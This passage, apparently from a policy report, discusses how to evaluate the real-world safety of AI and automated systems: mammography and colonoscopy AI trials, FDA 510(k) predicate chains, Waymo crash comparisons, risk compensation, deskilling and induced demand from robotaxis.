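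The types of cancer are more informative. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Each group had three low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel interprets this pattern as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. However, 33 of the 53 invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. The pattern makes widespread overdiagnosis less likely but doesn't rule it out.

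Kristina Lång, the trial's senior researcher, called the interval cancer rate "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality" in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*. A surrogate measure is a more frequent event that researchers use to predict a rarer harm. If she is right, the interval result is the best available guide to whether AI-supported screening saves lives, but that result is compatible with no effect. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three published analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

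### Silent running and replay in medicine

In a silent trial, the system analyses live cases while staff work as usual and nobody sees its output. This design puts patients at little risk, and each patient serves as their own comparison. But if the AI alone flags a mammogram and nobody follows it up, the analyst can't immediately tell a false alarm from a missed cancer. ScreenTrustCAD, a study of AI as an additional reader, dealt with this by keeping the trial only partly silent. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists first read the scans without seeing the AI's result. Any scan above a set risk score then went to a consensus conference, even if no radiologist had selected it.

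A silent trial also can't show how radiologists would behave if they saw the AI's output. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, with 55,581 women in Sweden and 15,953 in Hungary, that compared one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists on the same women. One radiologist plus AI found 4% to 5% more cancers, a much smaller gain than MASAI's 29%. The software and procedures differed, so the reason is uncertain, but Hernström and colleagues think that letting radiologists see scores and marks as they read may explain part of the difference. Radiologists also overrule the software. In MASAI they were told to recall women in the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was obviously false, yet they recalled only 38.9% of them.

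Running AI on old scans is cheaper still, but the results are easier to misread. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of Transpara on past mammograms. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 45% of the mammograms from women who later had interval cancers. That figure overstates the share of interval cancers that AI could prevent; MASAI's estimate was 12%. A high score helps only if a radiologist sees the cancer and recalls the woman, and some scores are high because of the wrong part of the image. For this reason, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two radiologists check whether the AI had marked the right place in earlier scans of 429 women with interval cancers.

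Replay is more useful for checking an update to a system that researchers have already tested in a trial. The newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of the interval cancers. These results suggest, without years of follow-up, that the update would not reduce interval cancers much further.

### Substantial equivalence in the United States

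Most medical AI reaches the American market through a different kind of comparison. Under the 510(k) process, a manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate, meaning that it is at least as safe and effective. The evidence required varies greatly between devices, as FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains, and need not include a clinical trial.

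The comparator is therefore a product, whereas MASAI's comparator was the care women were already receiving. A predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an earlier predicate, and so on. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes one such chain. In 2008 the FDA cleared a test that identifies where a tumour originated. Its predicate was software that helped diagnose autoimmune disease, and that software's predicate was a test for illicit drugs. All three used a computer program to compare a sample with a database.

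Performance can decline along a chain of predicates even when every device does the same job. Suppose the first program finds 80 of every 100 cancers when radiologists find 78. Five successors follow, each two points worse than its predecessor, a difference too small for the manufacturers' studies to detect. The last one finds 70, while radiologists have improved and now find 84. It has passed the comparison with its predecessor but misses 14 more cancers per 100 than current care. Real successors are often better than their predicates, but comparing each device only with its predecessor doesn't guarantee this.

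Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined the predicates of AI devices cleared in 2024. Of 141 different predicates, 137 had themselves been cleared through 510(k), and 50 did not use machine learning. The predicates' median age was 2.2 years. Care has little time to change between one device and the next when predicates are this recent, but a chain of predicates can add many devices in a decade. Predicates can also be faulty, and *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a predicate that its maker had recalled.

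Three counts suggest that few manufacturers fill the gap with trials:

- *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found randomised trials for six of 691 devices cleared by 2023.
- Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, covered 903 devices up to August 2024. FDA documents described a randomised study for 12 and another kind of prospective study for 41. For 218 devices, the documents stated that there had been no clinical performance study.
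- Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked 34 devices to registered trials, 30 of them prospective. Three trials had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as death or serious illness.

All three counts are probably too low. In the Windecker data, the study design was undisclosed for 259 of the 505 devices with a clinical study. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through registration numbers in FDA summaries, so they could have missed trials that university researchers ran after clearance. Even so, randomised evidence would be normal only if the true numbers were many times higher.

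It is reasonable to allow comparison with a predicate instead of requiring a new trial. MASAI took almost five years from its first participant to its main result, and newer software was available by then. Requiring such a trial for every update would keep improvements from patients. The comparison is also sound if somebody has tested the predicate against current care, but it is weak if nobody has done so for any predicate in the chain.

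Abulibdeh and colleagues propose post-clearance trials that enrol at least 2,000 patients and measure outcomes that matter to them. That might be enough for common outcomes, but at MASAI's rates 2,000 women would have only three or four interval cancers. An authority could instead require one large trial per type of device every few years, and allow other devices of that type to be compared with the tested product between trials. The FDA is reconsidering its approach for at least one class of product, and in August 2026 it asked for views on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI before launch and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

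### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo has applied replay to road deaths. *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles’ Riskiness* (Zanardi, Censi and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company reconstructed fatal crashes from detailed police reports and put its own software in place of a driver, such as the one who ran a red light or the one who was hit. In later work, Waymo compared its software with its NIEON driver model.

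This lets a developer test its software on fatal crashes that a small fleet might not encounter for many years. But the cases include only crashes that humans had, and software that never drinks or speeds will avoid many of those almost automatically. They leave out the dangerous moments that human drivers handled well and the crashes that only the software would cause.

Suppose a region has 100 fatal crashes a year, and the software avoids 90 of them in simulated replays of those crashes. If it would also cause 25 crashes that no human would have had, the total falls to 35, a reduction of 65% rather than 90%. If it would cause 95, the total rises to 105. The replays give the same result in both cases. They also depend on assumptions about how everyone else would have reacted to a car that behaved differently from the one in the police report.

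Zanardi and colleagues, some of whom work at Swiss Re, start from ordinary driving instead. They replay recorded journeys and make other road users behave progressively worse, for instance by having the driver behind look away for longer. The safety margin is the smallest amount of misbehaviour, λ, that makes a collision more likely than a small threshold ε:

**Safety margin = smallest λ for which P(collision at λ) > ε**

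A car that crashes only when the driver behind looks away for two seconds has a larger margin than one that crashes after one second. An authority without access to the software can calculate limits on the margin by assuming first that the car doesn't react at all, then that it reacts as well as possible. When the researchers deliberately made a driving policy worse, its margin shrank, as it should. Turning margins into a crash rate would require data on how often people misbehave and how badly. The method also focuses on other people's mistakes, so it too can miss crashes that begin with the car's own.

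### Could a city randomise robotaxis?

Rides could be randomised individually. An app that dispatches both robotaxis and human drivers could assign each willing passenger to one or the other at random and record every crash, including those on the way to the pickup. This would provide the crash rate of ride-hail drivers on the same kinds of trips, which public data lack. The trial would estimate r1 − r0, the change in the harm rate, but not the effect of additional journeys or delayed ambulances, because both groups of passengers share the same streets.

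Randomising whole cities would capture those effects, since the outcome would be all injuries in each city, but it would be very difficult in practice. A company launches where it has permission, customers, suitable weather and a depot, and random assignment could place it in a city with none of these. National governments rarely control every permission involved, and a handful of cities is too few for randomisation to reliably produce comparable groups.

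Fleets are also still small compared with total traffic. Waymo's figures imply about 81 million driverless miles in the Bay Area up to June 2026, while human drivers cover an estimated 8 billion miles or more a year in the San Francisco urban area. Even if Waymo had driven all its miles in one year and prevented 80% of the injury crashes on them, the area's injury crashes would have fallen by only about 0.8% that year.

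Waymo has launched in one city after another, so a study could compare trends in the earlier cities with trends in cities its cars had not yet reached. But Waymo chose the order and may have favoured cities where traffic was already changing. Expansion within a city is more promising, because there are more districts than cities to compare and a fleet can make up a larger share of a district's traffic than of a whole city's.

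An authority could make a randomised roll-out a condition of authorisation. If an operator were ready to serve 12 London districts, for example, a lottery could decide which it entered first, and the districts still waiting would provide the baseline. The operator would eventually serve all 12. Cars and passengers would cross district boundaries and blur the comparison, so neighbouring districts might have to launch together. There would probably be too few injuries to give a clear answer at first, but bus journeys, total traffic and ambulance response times could show much sooner whether the fleet was affecting other transport and emergency services.

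## Risk compensation: how people change when a system protects them

Randomising the order in which a fleet enters a city's districts would also capture any changes in people's behaviour in response to the system, which replays of past crashes leave out. Drivers may brake later if they trust their brakes, and pedestrians may step out in front of a car they expect to stop. The harm rate in use would then be higher than tests predicted.

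Risk compensation means that people take less care because they feel better protected. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention, describes people as accepting some perceived risk in exchange for an expected benefit, such as a quicker journey. If the perceived risk falls, they can give up some of the extra safety for more of the benefit. The paper distinguishes this from disinhibition, in which someone stops caring about the risk, as a drunk person might.

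Complacency and deskilling can also make a system less safe in use than in tests. Complacency is inattention that sets in because a system seldom fails, and deskilling is loss of skill through disuse. A driver who speeds up in fog because the car has automatic braking shows risk compensation. A driver whose mind wanders after weeks of faultless automated steering is complacent, and one who reacts clumsily in an emergency for lack of practice has lost skill.

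One way to tell compensation, complacency and deskilling apart is to switch the system off and make sure the user knows. A compensating driver should slow down and a complacent driver should start paying attention, but a deskilled driver will stay worse at driving until they have practised.

### Calculating the offset

Suppose a system would cut harm by 40% if everyone behaved as before, but the observed cut is 30%. The offset is the share of the expected benefit that was lost, in this case a quarter. Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, expresses the relationship as

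**Actual reduction = (1 + f) × expected reduction**

where f describes how people respond. Here f is −0.25. Evans, who researched road safety at General Motors, found examples across the whole range:

| Value of f | Effect on safety | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | Improves more than expected | Possibly the 1974 US speed limit, since crash rates also fell on roads it didn't cover |
| 0 | Improves as expected | Side beams inside car doors, which most people don't know about |
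| Between −1 and 0 | Improves less than expected | Studded tyres, with which Swedish drivers took a bend faster but still had more grip to spare |
| −1 | Doesn't change | Traffic signals, which changed the types of crashes but not the total |
| Below −1 | Gets worse | Painted pedestrian crossings, where cars hit about twice as many people per user as at unpainted ones |

The same offset increases the remaining harm by a larger proportion when a system prevents most harm. Suppose harm starts at 100 and people's riskier behaviour cancels a quarter of the reduction. The 40% system then leaves 70 instead of 60, a sixth more than expected. A system expected to cut harm by 90% leaves 32.5 instead of 10, more than three times as much.

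The formula can't show why a benefit is missing. If engineers had overestimated the first system, and it could never have cut harm by more than 30%, the formula would give an offset of one quarter even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

### Peltzman and the seat belt

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known claim of a full offset in 1975. American rules dating from 1966 required new cars to have seat belts and other safety devices, and engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman used economic and other trends to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules, and found that the rules had not reduced deaths overall. His data suggested that they had saved some people in cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal crashes.

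Peltzman's finding depended on a counterfactual baseline, and critics disputed how he had estimated it. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, judged the conclusions unwarranted. When Robertson changed the model to account for motorcycles and removed measures he considered misleading, the results supported the view that regulation had reduced deaths. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed the equations for trends over time and found them too unstable for prediction.

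Peltzman now calls the study "a primitive piece of work". In Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response. That understates the disagreement, because Robertson also concluded that the evidence did not support Peltzman's theory of driver behaviour.

Later researchers had better data, though they studied laws that make people wear seat belts rather than rules that make manufacturers fit them. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that wearing belts reduced total deaths and found no significant support for risk compensation. The reduction was much smaller than NHTSA's estimate, but this doesn't by itself show that drivers became less careful, since NHTSA's estimate may have been too high.

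Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data from 1997 to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles. Their main models showed no significant change in deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles. However, when they weighted states by population, the switch from a weaker law to a stronger one was associated with more deaths outside vehicles in three of four models. The laws may therefore have shifted some harm to people outside vehicles, but the evidence doesn't show that this fully offset the reduction in deaths inside them.

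### The Munich taxi trial

The Munich trial assigned taxi drivers at random to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so the driver can still steer during hard braking. Researchers collected crash data from 1981 to 1983, then studied driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. An analysis of German crashes had predicted that fitting anti-lock brakes to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10% to 15%.

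The cabs with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no change in the total. Their drivers seemed to take too little care on snow and ice, even allowing for the better brakes. But the crashes that the brakes appeared to cause were less severe than those they prevented, so Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, infers that the brakes reduced harm overall. The change in driving therefore offset roughly all of the brakes' effect on the number of crashes, but probably only part of their effect on harm.

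Random assignment matters here because drivers otherwise choose their own cars. German insurers found more crashes among cars with anti-lock brakes than among similar cars without them, but riskier drivers may have been more likely to buy the brakes.

A safety system can increase some kinds of crash even if the people using it are as careful as before. Evans compared seven General Motors models before and after anti-lock brakes became standard. On wet roads, cars with the brakes were about 32% less likely to hit the car in front, but about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react.

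Drivers' poor understanding of anti-lock brakes could also explain part of the missing benefit. Broughton and Baughan (2000), in *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents*, received replies from about 21,000 British car owners. After adjusting for mileage and other differences, they estimated that drivers with anti-lock brakes had 3% fewer accidents, with a 90% confidence interval from 12% fewer to 7% more. Drivers who knew more about the brakes reported fewer accidents in cars fitted with them. Training might recover some of the benefit if the cause is poor understanding, but it could make drivers who are compensating more confident and less careful.

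### Which protections people respond to

The evidence more often shows people offsetting part of a safety gain than all of it, and the offset tends to be larger when they notice the protection. In an experiment by Evans and a colleague, drivers waited at a junction and decided when to cross in front of an oncoming car. Better acceleration gave them an extra half-second of safety margin, but they used up 0.37 seconds (74%) of it by accepting shorter gaps. By contrast, Evans found no case in which road users measurably responded to a safety change they couldn't see.

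A protection being visible isn't enough to make people change their behaviour. Drivers know when they are wearing a belt, yet Evans puts f for belt laws between −0.1 and 0.2. He argues that people respond much more to how likely a bad outcome is than to how bad it would be. A belt makes a difference only in a crash, which most drivers seldom experience, while better brakes change how the car feels every day.

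Some researchers have proposed a stronger theory, risk homeostasis, which holds that drivers have a target level of risk per hour and adjust their behaviour until they return to it. If the theory were true, every value of f would be −1. Evans rejects it because most of the values he found were not −1, and because the American death rate per mile was more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988.

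### Drivers who supervise automation

Under partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while a driver supervises. The road-safety evidence suggests that the driver is likely to compensate, because they notice the help on every journey.

*Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* compared Israeli national records of three car safety systems with a year of speeding tickets. The systems were associated with more speeding tickets, but when the researchers used parking tickets as a sign of how readily people break rules, the association held only where there were also parking tickets. The researchers' interpretation is that people prone to violations adapt more strongly to the systems. Another possible explanation is that some people who like to drive fast choose cars with these systems.

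Speeding tickets don't measure attention, which is the greater concern when a driver has to correct the car's mistakes. Here is an invented example of how complacency can cancel an improvement:

| | Mistakes per million miles | Share the driver fails to correct | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Improved system, equally attentive driver | 100 | 1% | 1 |
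| Improved system, complacent driver | 100 | 10% | 10 |

A developer who tested the improved system with alert professional drivers would expect it to reduce crashes by 90%, but ordinary drivers, who seldom need to intervene, would get no reduction.

Britain's draft safety principles don't cover the moment when a self-driving car hands control back to a person. The Department for Transport intends to deal with this elsewhere in its rules. Until it does, a car's score on the principles shows how well the car drives, but not how safe it is when a person may have to take over.

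### When nobody is at the wheel

A driverless vehicle has no driver to compensate or become complacent, but other people still can. Staff who monitor a fleet remotely can become complacent, and passengers who feel safe may not fasten their seat belts. The Department for Transport considered a safety principle covering passenger risks such as unfastened belts, but left the matter to other rules.

People who stop driving regularly may also lose skill. Any crashes they have on the few occasions when they do drive add to the human crash figures and make the fleet look safer by comparison. Safer or easier travel may also lead people to travel more, but that changes their exposure to risk rather than how careful they are.

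Other road users may respond to how cautiously automated cars drive. One respondent told the Department for Transport that a standard above the careful and competent driver might provoke aggressive driving by humans stuck behind them. Crash records so far can't confirm or refute this prediction. In the IIHS data, other cars hit Waymos from behind far more often than Waymos hit them that way. Impatient drivers could produce that pattern, but so could a car that brakes promptly, as the results for anti-lock brakes show. The effect on other drivers could also be beneficial if a fleet that keeps to the speed limit slows the traffic behind it.

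Evans thinks painted crossings gave pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behaviour didn't justify. Similarly, pedestrians who learn that robotaxis reliably stop might step into the road more readily, including in front of cars driven by humans. A fleet's own crash reports would not include injuries from collisions with those human-driven cars, but these injuries belong in S, the term for harm to others in the net effect.

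### The Polish colonoscopy study

Medicine provides more direct evidence about what happens when people work without the AI they are used to. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer, so the rate is a surrogate for cancer prevention.

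Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then switched it on or off according to the date, as part of a randomised trial. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software.

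The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the result.

Doctors could see whether the AI was on, so a conscious decision to rely on it should not have affected the days when it was off. If AI caused the fall, it therefore probably did so through lost skill or habits that persisted. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Romańczyk thought over-reliance was part of the cause.

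The comparison between the two periods was not randomised, which is the main objection to it. The trial randomised whether AI was on after its introduction, but every doctor moved from the first period to the second at about the same time. Sánchez points out that trends over time, seasonal variation or changes in the patients could explain the lower detection. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of detection were still 31% lower in the second period, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients.

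Workload may also have changed. The study includes 795 procedures before AI and 1,382 afterwards (with and without AI), and the later total leaves out the first 100 at each centre. If the same doctors were doing at least 74% more colonoscopies, they may have had less time for each one. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

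Budzyń and Romańczyk told *GI & Hepatology News* that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, which they took as a sign of a real change in behaviour. One or two doctors are therefore unlikely to account for the result, but a busier winter could also have affected most of the doctors. The consequences for patients are also uncertain, because doctors found almost the same average number of advanced adenomas, the growths of most concern, per colonoscopy in both periods.

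### A Norwegian study that found no loss of skill

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
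|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A fall as large as the Polish estimate of 31% is therefore unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible.

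The Norwegian study doesn't show that the Polish result was wrong. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors had more than a year of additional practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss. The study also wasn't randomised, and it used different software and a different measure from the Polish one. The two studies make deskilling a plausible risk that an authority should measure, but they don't establish its size.

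If deskilling occurs, it can distort the results of even a randomised trial. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before AI arrives, and afterwards in 30% with AI and 22% without it. A trial that compares days with AI to days without it will show a gain of eight percentage points. But if the hospital had never bought the system, the rate would have stayed at 28%, so detection is only two points higher on AI days and six points lower on the other days than it would have been.

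### What an authority can measure

An authority can ask for months-long tests with ordinary users. For *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) lent instrumented cars to 12 people for two months, with anti-lock brakes working for one month and disabled for the other. They told the drivers that the study was about data-collection equipment. They found no significant difference between the two months in speed, following distance or any other measure of driving.

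An earlier experiment on a closed track found that drivers went faster with anti-lock brakes after hearing about their benefits and practising hard stops. Hearing about the benefits may account for the difference, since an NHTSA survey found that many drivers didn't know what the brakes did. A realistic test should therefore give users the same instructions and advertising that customers will receive. It also needs far more than 12 people, because a study that small can miss changes in behaviour that matter across a country.

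The test should also cover how people behave when they aren't using the system, such as drivers on roads where the automation doesn't work and doctors doing procedures without AI. Measurements have to begin before anyone uses the system, as they did in Poland and Norway, and should continue in a comparison group that never gets it. Neither study had such a group, which would have shown whether detection also fell that winter in centres without AI.

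To count harm to third parties, an authority needs records of all injuries in the area, broken down by type of road user, not only the crashes that the operator reports. It can also work out how much of the predicted benefit could be lost to changed behaviour before the system misses the required cut in harm. If tests predict a 40% cut and the authority requires at least 20%, the limit is half the benefit. The Munich drivers cancelled roughly all of the benefit as measured by the number of crashes, so for a protection that users notice every day, a developer needs evidence that the loss will be smaller.

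## Induced demand and the activities a system replaces

A deployment can change the harm rate, as when drivers or pedestrians take less care, and it can also change the amount of activity to which that rate applies. Induced demand is activity that happens only because the system made it cheaper or easier, such as a robotaxi ride by someone who would otherwise have stayed at home. Enough induced demand can increase total harm even when the harm rate falls, as in the invented city whose taxi mileage rose by 30%.

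### The break-even point

Suppose all of a fleet's passengers would otherwise have travelled by car, but the fleet covers more miles than those cars would have. Leaving aside effects on anyone else, total harm is r0E0 without the fleet and r1E1 with it, so the deployment reduces harm only if

**E1 ÷ E0 < r0 ÷ r1**

In the IIHS comparison of company reports with police records, Teoh and colleagues put r0 at 4.06 crashes per million miles and r1, for Waymo, at 1.28, a ratio of about 3.2. Waymo could therefore drive up to 3.2 miles for each car mile it replaced without increasing the number of crashes, which means at least 32% of its miles would have to replace car miles. The margin is wider for injury crashes, where the ratio is 5.3 on the IIHS figures and 5.6 on Waymo's own.

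Waymo argues that extra traffic is not a serious objection because its service would have to increase overall mileage by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. But with an 80% lower crash rate, the miles that Waymo replaces could grow by 400%, to five times the original number, before crashes increased. An 80% threshold would be right if Waymo replaced all human driving and the additional miles had the human crash rate.

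For a small fleet, though, the threshold is far below 80% of a city's traffic. If Waymo replaced 1% of the city's driving, a 4% increase in total traffic from its own cars would cancel the benefit, as would a 0.8% increase in human driving.

### When riders come from the bus

Some robotaxi passengers would have taken a bus, which changes the calculation because buses have few crashes per passenger. In a hypothetical example, a fleet drives 100 million miles in a year at Waymo's IIHS crash rate. Of those miles, 40 million replace car travel and 30 million replace bus travel, which is assumed to have 0.4 crashes per million miles. The other 30 million are new travel or driven empty, so they replace nothing.

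Without the fleet, the car miles would have produced about 162 crashes and the bus travel 12, or 174 in all. The fleet has 128. That is a cut of 27%, although the fleet's crash rate is 68% below the human rate. Other mixes give very different answers:

| Car miles replaced (millions) | Bus travel replaced (millions) | New or empty (millions) | Crashes without the fleet | Crashes with it | Change |
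|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 406 | 128 | −68% |
| 70 | 15 | 15 | 290 | 128 | −56% |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 174 | 128 | −27% |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 134 | 128 | −4% |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 97 | 128 | +32% |

The cars drive equally well in every row.

The assumed bus crash rate is per passenger mile, meaning one person travelling one mile. A bus with six crashes per million vehicle miles has a higher rate per vehicle mile than a human-driven car, but if it carries 15 people on average, it has only 0.4 crashes per million passenger miles. The example also assumes that each robotaxi mile replacing bus travel carries one person. A robotaxi carrying two people who would otherwise have taken the bus replaces two passenger miles for each mile it drives.

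Even the passenger-mile rate may overstate the fleet's benefit. If 30 people leave a bus route and the bus still runs, it covers the same distance and probably has about as many crashes as before. The 12 bus crashes would then happen anyway, and the reduction in the example would be 21%. The operator might eventually withdraw the bus, but then its remaining passengers would need another way to travel, and some would drive.

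### Empty miles

In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim (2026) found that Waymo's cars had a passenger on board for 53.6% of the miles they drove. The figure comes from the company's reports to California's transport regulator, which cover 86.3 million miles and 13.8 million trips between August 2023 and December 2025. The share rose from 36% in the first month and levelled off at 55% to 57% from mid-2025, leaving 43% to 45% of the miles empty.

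Having more cars and customers shortened Waymo's drive to each pickup, and the empty distance per trip fell from about 5.1 miles to 2.8. But the share of miles that cars spent repositioning and waiting for requests showed no clear trend.

These figures allow an estimate of crashes per trip. Waymo drove about 6.3 miles for each trip, 3.4 of them with a passenger on board. At the IIHS rates, Waymo would have 8 crashes per million trips, and private cars driving only the 3.4 miles would have 13.6. Waymo's crash rate is therefore 41% lower per trip, compared with 68% lower per mile. The estimate is rough because the IIHS rates include Phoenix and Austin and stop at the end of 2024.

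The result is different if the passenger would otherwise have used Uber. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that human ride-hail drivers travel more than 40% of their miles without a passenger, so a robotaxi's empty miles largely replace theirs. If human drivers travel 40% of their miles empty, the reduction per trip is about 65%. Whether an empty mile is extra therefore depends on what the passenger would have done without the robotaxi.

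Teoh and colleagues accept that having fewer people at risk in empty cars may reasonably count as a population benefit, but they caution that more traffic could reduce or reverse it. Empty cars don't appear to crash much less often per mile than occupied ones. They made up 48% of the crashed Waymos in the IIHS study and drove 46% of the miles in Abdelhalim's data, although the two sources cover different periods and places.

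### What riders would otherwise have used

A survey of ride-hailing with human drivers gives some idea of what such trips replace. Researchers at the University of California, Davis collected travel diaries in the San Francisco Bay Area, San Diego, and Los Angeles and Orange counties in 2018 and 2019. According to Streetsblog California's *Half of Uber, Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options* (2024), 47% of Uber and Lyft trips replaced public transport, carpooling, walking or cycling, and nearly 6% would not otherwise have happened. 48 Hills (2024) reports that the researchers tracked about 9,600 people and that the trips most often replaced public transport.

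Suppose robotaxi passengers had the same alternatives, 44% of the fleet's miles were empty, and all trips were equally long. Of 100 million fleet miles, only about 26 million would replace driving or taxis. If everything else had the assumed bus crash rate, there would be 117 crashes without the fleet and 128 with it, an increase of 9%. This is probably too pessimistic, since walking and cycling also have risks and the replaced taxis would also have driven empty miles. But it shows how much the estimate can differ from the 68% reduction that results if every robotaxi mile replaces a human ride-hail mile.

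The survey asked what people would do without ride-hailing, but Uber would still operate if an authority refused robotaxis. The more relevant question is therefore how many human-driven ride-hail trips robotaxis replace. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compares emailed receipts from 268 Uber customers who began using Waymo in the second half of 2025 with receipts from 9,493 who never used it. All lived in Los Angeles, the Bay Area or Phoenix.

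Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell by 13.8% among riders who adopted Waymo and by 13.2% among those who didn't. The adopters' total ride-hail trips, including Lyft and Waymo, rose from 22.8 to 25.3 per person, while the other group's fell from 12.9 to 11.4. If the adopters' total had fallen in the same proportion, they would have made about 20 trips each, roughly five fewer than they did.

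This suggests that Waymo replaced few Uber trips for these people, but the extra rides may have replaced driving or bus travel rather than adding journeys. The adopters were also unusually heavy users who chose to try the service. Someone might start using Waymo and take more rides of every kind because they had just sold their car, so the comparison doesn't establish what Waymo caused.

A Waymo representative told a panel that the company wants to be an alternative to owning a car, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Means Way Mo Cars According to Uber Docs* (2026). The article objects that Uber and Lyft promised the same and did not reduce car ownership. Surveys of robotaxi passengers, repeated as fares change, would provide better evidence than Waymo's stated aim or Uber and Lyft's record.

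### Easier travel and total traffic

Economists have measured induced demand most thoroughly for new roads. *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) used data on 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Comparing roads with traffic directly could mislead, because governments may build roads where they expect traffic to grow or where they hope to revive a declining city. Duranton and Turner therefore predicted each area's highways from a 1947 highway plan, railway lines in 1898 and explorers' routes from 1835 to 1850. After allowing for population and geography, they thought these old routes were unlikely to affect modern traffic except through the roads that followed them.

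Duranton and Turner found that 10% more interstate highway leads to about 10.3% more traffic on it. Most of this was new driving. Traffic diverted from other roads accounted for at most 10% of the increase, while commercial vehicles contributed 19% to 29% and households' additional driving 9% to 39%.

The finding weakens Waymo's argument that shared autonomous vehicles could greatly reduce traffic. If people shared cars and freed up road space, other drivers would probably use much of it. Sharing is also still limited, as Waymo carried only about 1.4 passengers per trip in California. By the same logic, though, extra robotaxis on streets that are already full may slow everyone down and discourage some human driving, so total traffic could rise by less than the fleet's extra miles. Duranton and Turner's evidence is weaker for city streets than for interstates, and it concerns road space rather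 than automation, so it can't be used to quantify either effect.

An experiment in Sacramento came closer to measuring automation itself. For *Real-World Simulations of Life with an Autonomous Vehicle Suggest Increased Mobility*, Harb, Walker and Malik (2021) gave 43 households a chauffeur for one or two weeks, to imitate owning a self-driving car, and tracked their travel before, during and after. According to *Glimpse of the Future*, the households had 60 hours of service a week, and the researchers chose them to differ in weekly mileage, demographics, preferred ways of travelling, barriers to mobility and where they lived.

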